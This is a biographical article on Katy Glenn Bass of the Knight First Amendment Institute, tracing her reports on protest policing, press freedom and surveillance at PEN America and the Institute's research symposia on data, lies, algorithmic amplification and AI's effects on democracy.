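# Katy Glenn Bass: from human-rights work and PEN America to research director of the Knight First Amendment Institute

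## Education, human-rights work and PEN America, to 2018

Katy Glenn Bass is a lawyer who has directed research at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University since 2018. The Institute, founded in 2016, works through litigation, research, policy advocacy and public education. According to *Katy Glenn Bass*, the Institute's staff profile, she directs all of its research initiatives, including essays, symposia and its program for visiting scholars. She previously worked in human-rights law and at PEN America, an association of writers, where she worked on reports about how officials treat reporters, authors and leakers.

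The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech, the press, assembly and religion. It begins "Congress shall make no law", but courts apply the same limits to states, cities and their police through the Fourteenth Amendment. It does not restrict private companies, so a user has no First Amendment claim against a social network that deletes their post. In *Who Gets to Speak?*, a November 2025 interview for the *Columbia Political Review*, Madeline Senate asked Glenn Bass how technology had changed constitutional debate. Glenn Bass answered that the framers saw government as the chief danger to rights and that courts built their doctrine on the same view, so the amendment has little bearing when a platform acts on its own. She added that officials also press companies to take speech down or leave it up, which complicates the matter.

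A government can suppress speech without banning it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech because they fear being watched or punished. This is hard to prove because an unwritten essay leaves no trace and a person who stays home from a march doesn't appear in arrest records. Much of Glenn Bass's work before 2018 ran into some form of this problem.

### Early posts and the policing of Occupy Wall Street

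Glenn Bass studied at Princeton University as an undergraduate and then took a law degree at Harvard, which gave her its Kaufman Pro Bono Service Award. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's announcement of her appointment, she worked for Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights in Harare and, in South Africa, for the International Crisis Group, which analyzes armed conflicts and how to prevent them. She also taught at Fordham Law School in New York, in the Walter Leitner International Human Rights Clinic, where law students carry out human-rights projects with outside organizations. Before joining PEN America, she directed clinical programming at the Center for Constitutional Transitions at New York University School of Law.

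*Suppressing Protest* (July 2012), a report by the Protest and Assembly Rights Project, lists "Katherine Glenn", adjunct professor of law at Fordham, as one of three lead authors, with Sarah Knuckey of NYU and the human-rights lawyer Emi MacLean. It examines the official response to Occupy Wall Street, the movement against economic inequality that set up camp in Zuccotti Park in lower Manhattan on September 17, 2011. Seven law school clinics had formed the project in January 2012, and the New York study was to be the first of a series covering several cities.

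Over eight months, the researchers reviewed thousands of news reports and hundreds of hours of video, observed marches, and interviewed protesters, journalists, lawyers and policing experts using a standard interview guide. They then assessed the evidence against international human-rights law on assembly and expression, which binds the United States. An appendix lists 130 alleged incidents of physical force in New York that the researchers thought the authorities should investigate. The study describes officers trapping marchers behind lines and barriers (kettling), closing public spaces for changing reasons, arresting journalists and keeping peaceful political activity under surveillance. The researchers put arrests nationwide at more than 7,000 in ten months. They argued that such practices make people afraid to attend even peaceful assemblies, which is a chilling effect.

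All 130 are allegations, and the authors present them as such. They withheld officers' names to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. The police side is thin because the New York Police Department twice refused in writing to meet the team, and the mayor's office did not reply. Two of the researchers also served as legal observers at the protests. Police arrested and charged one of them and briefly detained the other twice, which gave the team direct knowledge and, a skeptic might say, a grievance. There was also a bias in the other direction, because the team would not interview anyone with a pending case unless that person's lawyer agreed. After so many arrests, this ruled out many witnesses.

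The lawyers complained of "near-complete impunity" and counted one officer who had faced discipline, according to WRVO's *Report Finds 'Widespread Human Rights Violations' In Policing Of Occupy Protests* (2012), published the day the report was released. They wanted a new protest-policing policy, an independent review and an inspector general for the police, and asked the Justice Department to step in if the city did nothing. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe later published its own first findings on assembly rights in the United States. According to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it also urged limits on police force and prompt investigation of misconduct, which supports the lawyers' remedies but does not verify any incident they listed.

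### PEN America

Glenn Bass joined PEN America, then called PEN American Center, in 2014. The American Civil Liberties Union's *PEN American Center* describes it as a New York association of authors, editors and translators that campaigns for free expression and helps endangered writers. It is the largest branch of PEN International, which dates from 1921. In 2014 and 2015 she was deputy director of free expression programs. The Knight Institute's profile says that she "supervised" PEN's reports. Of the three main ones, she co-wrote one, drafted another and edited the third.

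On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, and weeks of protest followed. PEN published *Press Freedom Under Fire in Ferguson*, which continued the work of the Occupy study, on October 27. In a sworn declaration accompanying the ACLU of Missouri's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2014), Glenn Bass stated that she co-wrote the report. She and her colleagues compiled 52 alleged violations of press freedom, most of them from August 12 to 20. The alleged violations included 21 arrests of journalists, 13 threats with weapons or bodily harm, 11 cases of obstruction, and 7 cases in which police tear-gassed, shot rubber bullets at or pushed members of the press.

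PEN again listed incidents, each with its source, and set out the relevant law, this time starting with the First Amendment. Under the case law PEN cited, officials may limit when, where and how reporters gather news only if the limits do not depend on the content of the reporting, are as narrow as possible, serve a significant government interest and leave other channels open. Several federal appeals courts have also recognized a right to film police at work. PEN also cited Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the United States and protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". By then, a federal judge had blocked a police rule that people on the street could not stand still for more than five seconds.

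Some of the cases are well documented but still open to dispute. On August 13 a tear gas canister landed among the cameras of an Al Jazeera America crew, and a local television station caught it on video. A spokesman for one of the police departments present said that his officers had not fired the canister and that he doubted anyone had aimed at the crew. A crew member said that officers a few feet away had spoken with the crew and knew who they were. PEN printed both accounts. In another case, also on video, an officer pointed a rifle at a man who was livestreaming and threatened to kill him. The officer's superiors took him off duty, and he resigned.

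Glenn Bass inferred from the number and variety of such reports that some officers were deliberately trying to stop the media from recording events. The inference is reasonable, but a tally of allegations does not prove intent by itself, and PEN conceded several facts that weaken it. Some people in the crowds had fired guns. Many journalists found it hard to tell reporters from protesters, and the 21 arrests include that of Antonio French, a St. Louis alderman whom PEN counted as a citizen journalist because he was posting video and live reports. PEN answered this last point with its best argument, which is that the public has the same right as the press to film police in public, so an officer who mistakes a reporter for a bystander has no excuse for threatening either.

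Glenn Bass also wrote the letter in which PEN America (2014) asked Attorney General Eric Holder for a federal investigation. Within three weeks, the ACLU of Missouri had attached the report to a motion on behalf of Mustafa Hussein, a livestreamer whom an officer had threatened over the light on his camera. The ACLU used it to support the argument that police interference in Ferguson was a custom rather than a series of isolated incidents.

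A catalog of arrests leaves out people who kept quiet, so PEN used surveys to learn about them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that US agencies were collecting communications on a vast scale. That autumn, before Glenn Bass arrived, PEN surveyed 520 American writers, and Common Dreams' *Scared Silent* (2013) reported that many were censoring themselves. A year later PEN put many of the same questions to writers abroad. Glenn Bass promoted this survey in person at a PEN congress in Bishkek and drafted the resulting report, PEN America's *Global Chilling* (2015). An outside research firm, the FDR Group, wrote the questionnaire and analyzed the answers.

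Between August 28 and October 15, 2014, 772 writers in 50 countries answered PEN's survey, in eight languages. PEN asked what they had done over the past year or two because they thought a government might be monitoring their communications. It grouped the writers by whether Freedom House, a US organization, rated their countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage who had taken the action, and the figure in parentheses also includes those who had seriously considered it.

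| Form of self-censorship | Free (467 writers) | Partly Free (63) | Not Free (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided writing or speaking on a topic | 20 (34) | 38 (44) | 41 (61) |
| Cut back or avoided social media | 31 (42) | 40 (46) | 41 (53) |
| Avoided topics in calls or emails | 20 (31) | 29 (38) | 53 (68) |
| Avoided certain searches or websites | 15 (26) | 11 (18) | 19 (26) |

PEN America led with the combined figures and concluded that self-censorship in democracies was approaching the levels of unfree countries. The figures for web searches support that conclusion, but those for phone calls and emails do not, because writers in Not Free countries were more than twice as likely to have avoided a topic. The finding that writers everywhere were "equally worried" is based on the 75 percent in Free countries and 80 percent in Not Free ones who were very or somewhat worried, but the gap was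 wider among those who were very worried, at 36 and 53 percent. The Intercept (2015) stressed at the time that the respondents had selected themselves.

PEN acknowledged that the sample was not random. No master list of the world's writers exists, and the invitation traveled mostly through PEN's own centers. Writers indifferent to surveillance may have deleted the email, which would inflate the results. The survey ran only online, so the most fearful writers may have refused to answer, which would deflate them. The 168 people who did not name their country, 22 percent of the sample, are excluded from every comparison in the table. There was no earlier survey of the same writers, so the figures cannot show that self-censorship had risen since Snowden. They do show that a good number of writers in democracies said they had dropped subjects for fear of surveillance. PEN used the results to urge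 Congress to let the legal basis for bulk collection of phone records lapse in June 2015 unless reforms came first.

The third report, PEN America's *Secret Sources* (2015), started from Snowden's own position. President Obama and other officials had said that Snowden should have raised his concerns through internal channels. Defense One's *Intelligence Whistleblowers Need More Protection, Advocate Group Argues* (2015) summarized the report as finding, emphatically, that he could not have done so safely. The report's credits name Shelley Walden, formerly of the Government Accountability Project, as researcher and co-author and Glenn Bass as editor; PEN America's *The Dangers to National Security Whistleblowers* describes Glenn Bass as the report's supervisor.

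PEN reached that conclusion by reading the statutes. According to the report, as cited by Common Dreams (2015), at least 57 federal laws protect whistleblowers or witnesses, and they differ in whom they cover. A 2012 act strengthened the rights of most federal employees but left out the intelligence agencies. Intelligence contractors, including Snowden, lost most of their existing rights under a law that Congress passed in January 2013. Even a full employee of an intelligence agency was protected only when reporting illegality, gross waste, abuse of authority or danger to the public, and only when reporting to designated recipients such as an inspector general. These protections did not cover someone who objected to a program that the agency and Congress had approved as lawful. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records was such a program until May 2015, when a federal appeals court held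 it illegal.

People who went to the press instead risked prosecution under the Espionage Act, which the Obama administration had used against more than twice as many leakers as all previous administrations combined. PEN America wanted Congress to let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest. The report acknowledges that a Senate staffer thought such a defense would be "tricky" to pass because the public interest is subjective, and that some experts feared Congress would make the act harsher if it reopened it.

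*Secret Sources* tests government conduct against the same First Amendment cases and the same treaty article as the Ferguson report, but uses interviews in place of the list of incidents. Its weak point is that whistleblowers, their lawyers and sympathetic scholars talked at length, whereas the Justice Department and several inspectors general declined or did not reply. The report's reading of the statutes does not depend on the interviews, but its claim that prosecutions had chilled sources and reporters relies more heavily on them. PEN had surveyed writers but had no similar survey of government employees.

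By the time Glenn Bass left for the Knight Institute in 2018, her title at PEN was director of free expression research and policy.

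## Building the Knight Institute's research program, 2018 to 2023

Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation founded the Knight Institute in 2016, each contributing $30 million. Columbia Magazine's *First Amendment Institute Established at Columbia* (2016) describes it as an independent nonprofit, meant in part to support lawsuits that news organizations could not easily afford alone. In an early case, the Institute sued President Trump for blocking critics on Twitter. Columbia News' *President Bollinger's Impact on Free Speech* describes the case as setting a precedent for treating officials' accounts as digital town squares, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling as moot in 2021, after Trump had left office.

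The research program began with David Pozen, a Columbia law professor. Columbia Law School's *David Pozen Named Knight Institute Visiting Scholar* (2017) announced his appointment that July. Pozen edited the Knight Institute's first essay series, *Emerging Threats*, on structural dangers to free expression such as fake news, powerful private platforms and government secrecy. Tim Wu, also of Columbia Law School, wrote the opening essay, "Is the First Amendment Obsolete?" Balkinization's *Introducing Emerging Threats Essays* (2017) summarizes Wu's observation that troll armies, propaganda robots and "flooding" may lie beyond the amendment's reach as courts have traditionally read it. Flooding drowns out a speaker with other speech, whereas the amendment chiefly guards against bans. The program was therefore already examining automated speech before Glenn Bass arrived.

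Katy Glenn Bass joined the Knight First Amendment Institute in the summer of 2018 to develop an interdisciplinary program on the trends affecting free expression in the digital age. The program was not yet very interdisciplinary, since its second visiting scholar, Jamal Greene, was, like the first, a Columbia law professor. Writers for Greene's series, *Free Speech Futures*, were asked to think past existing First Amendment doctrine. Some wrote about technical design. Mike Masnick, for instance, proposed rebuilding online speech around shared protocols instead of company-owned platforms, and Jamie Lee Williams examined how far government may regulate bots.

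### How the program works

On larger projects, Glenn Bass works with a visiting scholar who leads a theme. The Knight Institute's *Call for Papers* for its 2022 symposium on lies describes the process most fully. Scholars, advocates and litigators sent Glenn Bass a 250-word abstract by mid-November 2021. She and the visiting scholar planned to commission six to twelve papers of 8,000 to 12,000 words each, and a sole author would receive $6,000. First drafts were due on March 1. The organizers returned comments and circulated the drafts so that all participants would read one another's work before the public symposium. Authors then revised their papers for publication in a law review or an edited book, and wrote a short summary for the Institute's website.

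The Knight Institute ultimately announced 13 papers. Glenn Bass and the visiting scholar chose and edited them, and the call does not mention anonymous peer review. This process can produce an essay on a current controversy fairly quickly, but it gives two people considerable influence over which arguments appear.

The Knight Institute does not endorse an essay's arguments by publishing it, nor does Glenn Bass by editing it. According to its *Research* page, the Institute advances its own positions through litigation and a separate series called Policy Papers. Its research program lets scholars present positions "sometimes different from our own", both to enrich public debate and to improve the Institute's own understanding. The two kinds of publication can look alike on the website. The *Essays and Scholarship* page lists "A Safe Harbor for Platform Research", a policy paper by Institute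 lawyers and others that proposes legal protection for people who study platforms, close to an essay on regulating AI by two outside scholars. Only the policy paper states the Institute's position.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of her counts eight major symposia and names five, including one from 2024 and one from 2025. An older biography, which the Institute supplied to the Social Science Research Council, counts five and names only the three discussed below. One of the three symposia left unnamed in the newer profile is very probably "Permission to Speak Freely?", on the speech of government employees, which the Legal History Blog (2023) advertised for April 2024. That event and the two named ones from 2024 and 2025 would account for the increase from five to eight. The other two unnamed symposia would then date from 2023 or earlier, and the most likely candidates are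 the Institute's projects on the monopoly power of the tech giants and on "mapping" social media. Both biographies put the program's output at more than 60 essays, so that figure is probably out of date in the newer one.

Glenn Bass returned to the policing of reporters in an article with Joel Simon. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, she also convened a closed meeting in October 2023 on jawboning, in which officials pressure platforms to change what they allow.

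### Data and Democracy

Amy Kapczynski, a Yale law professor who studies public health and access to medical data, arrived in 2019. The Knight Institute introduced her as its third visiting scholar. The Covid-19 pandemic began during her year there. In spring 2020, Glenn Bass asked her in *Big Data, Access to Public Health Information* whether the public had the information it needed.

Kapczynski thought it did not. Drug companies run most trials of their own products and tend to publish the favorable results, she said, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases only summaries of much of the data because it treats the rest as commercial secrets. The agency had declined to name the first drug to run short because of the pandemic. Kapczynski wanted the FDA to publish full trial reports voluntarily and Congress to step in. The interview does not include the companies' case for secrecy.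 Glenn Bass asked how to balance the need for a single government message in an emergency against the need for individual officials to correct that message when politics distorts it. She had met a version of this conflict in PEN's work on whistleblowers. Kapczynski answered that a government needs a clear message but may not make its scientists lie for political reasons. Asked about contact-tracing apps, she warned that people who feel watched all the time change what they do, which is the idea behind the chilling effect.

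The Law and Political Economy Project at Yale co-sponsored the symposium, which took place online on October 15 and 16, 2020. In her announcement for the Knight Institute, Glenn Bass wrote that the symposium would address how the law must adapt as technology for collecting and analyzing data changes democratic processes. The institute's *Data and Democracy* project page lists computer scientists, political scientists and information scholars as well as lawyers among the authors.

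Bertrall Ross and Douglas Spencer contributed one of the more concrete arguments, which Kapczynski summarizes in her 2021 introduction to the Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy* essays. Laws of the 1990s that were meant to make registration easier and prevent fraud also gave political parties detailed records about voters, which the parties used to focus on people likely to vote. Poorer people vote less often, so the parties contacted them less, which probably lowered their turnout further and gave the parties even less reason to contact them the next time. The evidence is a correlation between access to detailed data and weaker mobilization of low-income voters, so it does not show how much of the decline the data caused. It still gives reason to doubt that opening up data helps democracy, an assumption that comes naturally to free-speech organizations.

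Several essays dealt with AI, which in 2020 mostly meant software that predicts, scores and sorts. Kapczynski gave the example of a Covid-19 risk program that predicted worse outcomes for patients whose scans carried a particular font, because hospitals with sicker patients happened to use that font. Hannah Bloch-Wehba studied government agencies' purchases of such tools. The Freedom of Information Act covers only information that the government controls, and vendors often keep the important parts to themselves. She proposed that agencies write disclosure requirements into their purchase contracts.

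Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq considered how a democracy should regulate AI systems in general. They doubted that it could rely on individual consent, because the flow of data shapes the preferences people express when they consent. Someone who has used similar apps for years agrees to a new app's terms partly because they have grown used to such terms. Cuéllar and Huq preferred forward-looking policy tailored to each institution over a framework of individual rights, and they did not want to leave all the regulation to one agency. Frank Pasquale shared their doubts about consent but favored broad licensing rules for some algorithms and outright bans on the most dangerous technologies. They disagreed about how far anyone can judge a technology before seeing where a particular hospital or police force uses it. Glenn Bass interviewed Huq and Bloch-Wehba about their papers for the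 Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy Podcast*, more than three years before the Institute devoted a project to AI.

### Lies, Free Speech, and the Law

Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago Law School was the Knight Institute's visiting scholar in 2021 and 2022. By then, many Americans believed false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Courts have long assumed that the best remedy for harmful speech is more speech. In their call for papers, Lakier and Glenn Bass asked whether that still holds when the public is divided and a correction can disappear among other posts, and whether any legal remedy would do more harm than the lies themselves. The Institute's *New Research Project Focuses on Lies and the Law* describes plans for six roundtables on subjects such as elections, the press and social media, followed by the symposium.

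The authors had conflicting Supreme Court precedents to debate. In 1964 the Court wrote that even a false statement can help people see the truth more clearly. Ten years later it wrote that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about a man who lied about winning a military medal, it moved back toward the earlier view. As a result, government may punish fraud, false advertising and defamation of individuals, but it can almost never restrict a political lie.

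At the symposium on April 8, 2022, Eugene Volokh of UCLA argued that the law should categorically protect lies about the government, because a ban would also catch honest mistakes, some opinions and occasionally the truth. Deborah Pearlstein of Cardozo School of Law pointed out how much false speech the law already regulates, from perjury to the impersonation of officials. The two positions are compatible, because Pearlstein's examples mostly concern settings with settled procedures for establishing facts, such as courtrooms, while Volokh was worried about officials judging the truth of criticism aimed at themselves. Both wrote for the first group of published essays. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knight Institute Publishes First Essays from 'Lies, Free Speech, and the Law'* reports their publication and includes a summary by Glenn Bass, who wrote that the First Amendment is the main constraint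 on government power in this area.

Columbia News' *Symposium Suggests Large-Scale Societal Changes Are Needed* reports, as one of the day's main conclusions, that social and institutional change may work better against harmful lies than new laws would. A Knight Institute staff writer wrote the article, so it gives the organizers' view of the event. Heidi Kitrosser, then at the University of Minnesota, offered one version of this idea when she suggested that government scientists, economists and public universities could supply reliable knowledge if professional norms and some political independence protected them. She conceded that people may not trust them. Lakier said that she had deliberately moved the discussion away from "its familiar focus on Big Tech", to which the next project returned.

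### Facebook and algorithmic amplification

Glenn Bass had been discussing that subject in public since at least 2021. Facebook suspended Donald Trump after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6 of that year, and referred the case to its Oversight Board, which it had created to review such decisions. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had set no time limit, and gave the company six months to decide again. In *Taking Stock of Facebook vs. Trump*, Justin Hendrix (2021) interviewed Glenn Bass about the ruling, along with Erin Shields of MediaJustice, which had campaigned for a permanent ban.

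The Knight Institute had asked the Board not to rule until Facebook commissioned and published an independent study of how its own design and policies had contributed to the attack. Glenn Bass said Facebook was trying to reduce a large problem with its platform to a yes-or-no question about one user. She objected that the Board could review only decisions about individual posts and accounts, not how Facebook amplified posts or recommended groups. The Board had sent Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer several, including ones about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Glenn Bass called the Board's members thoughtful people with an inadequate mandate. The Knight Institute had welcomed the appointment of Jamal Greene, one of the co-chairs, while noting doubts about the Board's autonomy and power.

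Shields wanted advocates to stop lending the Board legitimacy. Glenn Bass saw some use in it, because its early rulings had exposed how inconsistently Facebook applied its rules and had shown that the rules were not available in Punjabi. She also thought the ruling laid the groundwork for a permanent ban. Facebook instead set a two-year suspension that June and restored the account in early 2023. She said that critics who called the suspension a First Amendment violation knew better, and that platforms have their own First Amendment right to choose whom they host.

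Her most consequential point for the research program was that the Board should not demand Facebook's code, because its members would not understand it but other people would. Those people faced legal risk. Facebook's terms of service prohibited automated collection of even public data, and Glenn Bass warned that researchers who broke the terms might be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States*, which reduced the risk but did not give anyone access to the data.

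In 2022 she and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, issued a call for a symposium titled "Optimizing for What? Algorithmic Amplification and Society", held on April 27 and 28, 2023. Algorithmic amplification is the way a platform's ranking and recommendation software gives some posts more reach than others. Narayanan wrote an essay in 2023 on how this software works, and he later wrote for the Institute about AI.

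When someone opens an app, the software gathers many posts that it could show. For each one it estimates, from past behavior, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. With only likes and comments, the calculation is:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment)

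Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking an angry political post and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it. For a friend's holiday photograph, the chances are 20 percent and 0.2 percent. If a like counts for 1 and a comment for 20, the political post scores 0.30 and the photograph 0.24, so the political post comes first. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.21, and the order reverses even though nobody has removed a post or judged its content. The user's response then becomes data for the next round of predictions, so a small change in the weights can also affect what people choose to post.

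The symposium's title refers to this choice of what to maximize. Kapczynski had written in 2021 that there were "ample reasons to be concerned" that feeds built to maximize engagement also spread disinformation and deepen polarization. That concern is difficult to test because, as she pointed out, a newspaper's critics can all look at the same front page, while every Facebook user sees a different feed. A researcher who wants to know whether Facebook favored a post needs data from many accounts and a baseline, such as a chronological feed. Lawyers can supply neither the data nor the baseline. Any rule about amplification also has to survive the platforms' own First Amendment claims, and lawyers cannot easily draft one without knowing what the software measures. Computer scientists therefore had a central place in the program before chatbots became its subject.

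Other technical authors have since tried to offer regulators more usable proposals. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and Frances Haugen propose classifying algorithmic feeds by analogy with vehicles in the Knight Institute's *Occasional Papers*. Haugen is the former Facebook employee who disclosed internal company documents in 2021.

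## The turn to artificial intelligence, from February 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before the Knight Institute's symposium on algorithmic amplification. On February 20, 2024, the Institute and Columbia's engineering school held their first joint event, a symposium titled "Generative AI, Free Speech, and Public Discourse". Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, pictures or other content on request.

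Shih-Fu Chang, the engineering dean, and Jameel Jaffer, the Institute's executive director, wrote a welcome letter for the printed program, Columbia Engineering's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024). They described public discourse as the messy process through which people decide how they will be governed, and wrote that "now machines are in the conversation, too". They noted dire warnings about disinformation and elections, then asked whether the same tools could help people think critically and what legal and ethical frameworks that would require.

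Columbia Engineering's *Symposium* (2024) lists four projects that received seed money from the two institutions. Xia Zhou worked on protecting videos of live speeches from forgery by modulating the light in the room, which gives every recording a coded signal that a forger would struggle to reproduce. Junfeng Yang's project, which Carl Vondrick presented, detected machine-written text by having a language model rewrite it, since a model tends to change machine prose less than human prose. Kathy McKeown wanted software that could summarize the opinions of vulnerable groups without bias, and Lena Song studied AI as a way to make the law more accessible and courts more legitimate.

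Glenn Bass helped introduce these presentations and moderated the second of the day's two panels, on legal and philosophical questions. Two of her panelists, James Grimmelmann of Cornell and Camille François of Columbia, thought the most immediate danger was that fake content and accounts would overwhelm online platforms. François also objected that the focus on deepfakes and watermarks drew attention away from unintended harms, such as a chatbot giving citizens the wrong voting information. Her objection applies to half of the seed projects, because tools that detect fakes cannot catch a chatbot's unintended errors.

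Bernard (2024) reports in *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* that Glenn Bass said people should not assume that generative AI is harder to work through than earlier media crises, or that society is worse equipped for it. Other speakers had brought up the printing press, which also unsettled ideas about which texts to trust. Glenn Bass also complained, Bernard writes, that universities often value cross-disciplinary work less than conventional research. Jaffer considered such work unavoidable. He told Currin in *Engineering x Free Speech* that nobody could answer the hardest free-speech questions of the digital age without engineers and computer scientists.

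Bernard heard "surprisingly little discussion" of how generative AI in particular affects public discourse. Speakers kept returning to online speech and social media. The Institute was still asking mostly about platforms and had not yet worked out which problems were new.

### Seth Lazar and sociotechnical AI safety

That August the Institute appointed Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, as Senior AI Advisor for the 2024–25 academic year. In the Institute's announcement, *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024), Jaffer said the project was meant to ensure that people build and govern AI tools in ways that support democracy. He wanted Lazar to take part in the Institute's litigation and policy work as well as its research. Lazar said that AI's effects on democracy "may far outstrip its current contribution to misinformation and polarization",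 because more autonomous systems were entering economic and political life. He was concerned about the actions AI systems take as well as their output, which had been the February speakers' main worry.

Lazar hoped to build up the field of sociotechnical AI safety, which studies the risks of advanced AI by examining people, institutions and power together with the technical system. Besides asking whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as a purely technical researcher might, sociotechnical researchers ask who can change the model, who depends on it, and what happens to those people when it fails.

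As an example, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in its call for abstracts for the project that as people rely more on AI assistants to get through misinformation and AI-generated "slop", they may create single points of failure and control. If a million voters asked one assistant for the registration deadline and it gave the wrong date, all of them would get the same wrong answer. If they were split evenly among ten assistants, one assistant's mistake would reach only 100,000 of them, and the other nine would contradict it. But ten assistants built on the same underlying model would probably share the mistake. *Navigating Generative AI and its Impact on the Future of Public Discourse* (Fan, 2024) reports that François had raised this problem in February, when she said she did not want a "mono-culture of content" from a handful of models.

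The same dependence lets the company that owns the assistant change its answers about a candidate for all million voters at once. An official who persuades or forces the company can do the same. Greater accuracy reduces the risk of failure but may increase the risk of this kind of control, because people rely most on an assistant that is usually right. Some remedies therefore have to come from outside the model. The Institute invited papers on market design, investigative journalism, civil liability and strategic litigation, as well as on the design and testing of AI systems.

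### The call for abstracts

The Institute defined democratic freedoms as including, at a minimum, people's civil and political liberties in a democracy and their right to stable, working democratic institutions. It argued that AI could strain the conditions these freedoms depend on. AI could concentrate wealth and computing power in companies that voters cannot control, and its environmental effects could cause conflicts over resources. AI agents might give attackers an advantage in cybersecurity, although the organizers also cited a more optimistic view. Governments and companies would expand their surveillance. AI companions might radicalize people one at a time, and widespread job losses might make extremism more attractive.

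Some of these threats were better established than others. Governments were already using AI for surveillance in 2024, but the organizers cited no evidence that AI companions had radicalized anyone or that job losses from AI would contribute to extremism.

The organizers suggested four groups of questions:

- **Aims:** what it means for an AI system to be safe, which democratic freedoms a society full of advanced AI should secure, and how to find out what the public wants.
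- **Threats:** how AI agents or governments using AI might undermine democracy, and how researchers could attach more precise probabilities to such dangers.
- **Interventions:** what law, journalism, markets and public participation could add to technical safeguards.
- **Methods:** what this kind of research needs in order to take place, and what is wrong with existing AI safety research. Authors could even propose replacing sociotechnical AI safety with something else.

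The organizers also acknowledged that the premise might be mistaken. They wrote that research progress might plateau, and that fears for democracy might be overblown, either because democracies have their own ways of adjusting to new technology or because the real threats to them are much deeper. The second doubt resembles Glenn Bass's remark in February about earlier media crises. AI has kept advancing since then, so there is now little reason for the first doubt. The second is harder to settle, because advances in AI don't show whether democracies can adapt to them.

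Lazar and Glenn Bass selected the abstracts with help from the Institute's staff and scholars. They planned on 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words, each with an honorarium of $6,000. Abstracts were due on September 20, 2024, and drafts on October 25, less than a month after authors learned they had been chosen. The Institute scheduled a closed workshop for November 18 and 19, where authors would critique one another's drafts. It expected people from technology companies and national AI safety institutes to join them. Unlike the 2022 call on lies, this one included peer review, and the Institute wanted revised drafts early enough for that review to take place before the public symposium.

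The competition was less open than the number of papers suggests. The call lists twelve confirmed participants, including Lazar, Arvind Narayanan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had written for *Data and Democracy*. At least eight of the twelve later wrote or co-wrote AI essays for the Institute. Inviting established scholars gave a young field some credibility, but it probably left fewer places for people the organizers did not already know.

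Glenn Bass also worked on subjects other than AI that autumn. On October 17 and 18, a week before the AI drafts were due, the Institute held "Regardless of Frontiers", an exhibition and symposium on how governments use international borders to justify censorship and surveillance. She had signed the Institute's *Call for Participation*. The event's title came from the treaty article on free expression that PEN had cited in its Ferguson report. Siena Anstis and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab drew on interviews with more than 100 activists, journalists and others living abroad who believed their countries of origin had targeted them with harassment, disinformation or spyware.

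One paper, by Chinmayi Arun, did deal with AI. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. *Knight Institute Symposium on the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders* summarizes Arun's argument that the same right to receive ideas should protect Americans' access to foreign-owned platforms and AI models. On this view, if the government blocked a Chinese chatbot, its American users could object even if the Chinese company had no First Amendment rights.

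### The April 2025 symposium

The Institute and Columbia Engineering held a smaller campus event on February 20, 2025, where Columbia researchers presented possible beneficial uses of AI. "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms" followed on April 10 and 11, in person and online. Sobieski (2025) shared the titles and descriptions of its seven panels with an online civic-technology group.

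| Panel | Subject |
|---|---|
| Regulating AI in a Time of Democratic Upheaval | How to regulate general-purpose AI while the global political order is changing |
| AI Agents' Democratic and Economic Impacts | How software agents built on language models may change politics and the economy |
| Evaluation and Design of Safe AI | What narrowly technical safety research misses |
| Using AI to Enhance Democracy | Whether AI can help polarized citizens reach agreement |
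| Reframing AI in the Digital Public Sphere | Whether newer AI can serve public debate better than earlier AI has |
| AI, Freedom of Expression, and Democratic Backsliding | How to reconcile safe AI with freedom of expression |
| Transitions to Transformative AI | How society can prepare for far more powerful systems |

Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, gave the first day's keynote. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard scholar of protest movements, gave the second day's keynote, right after the panel on freedom of expression.

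That panel connected AI most directly with the Institute's original subject. Its description, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), begins with alignment, the methods companies use to shape how a model behaves. The organizers wrote that companies use some of these methods to avoid liability and public embarrassment, and that this affects what users can express. Those users include jailbreakers, who word their requests to get around a model's refusals.

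In one common alignment method, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This training can also pass on the raters' opinions. At the February 2024 symposium, Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford reported that it tends to push models toward the liberal opinions common among highly educated Americans. A company that only wants a polite product may therefore also change the product's political leanings. Users may find this harder to notice than algorithmic amplification, because people can still find a post that has little reach, but a chatbot's user never sees the answer a differently trained model would have given.

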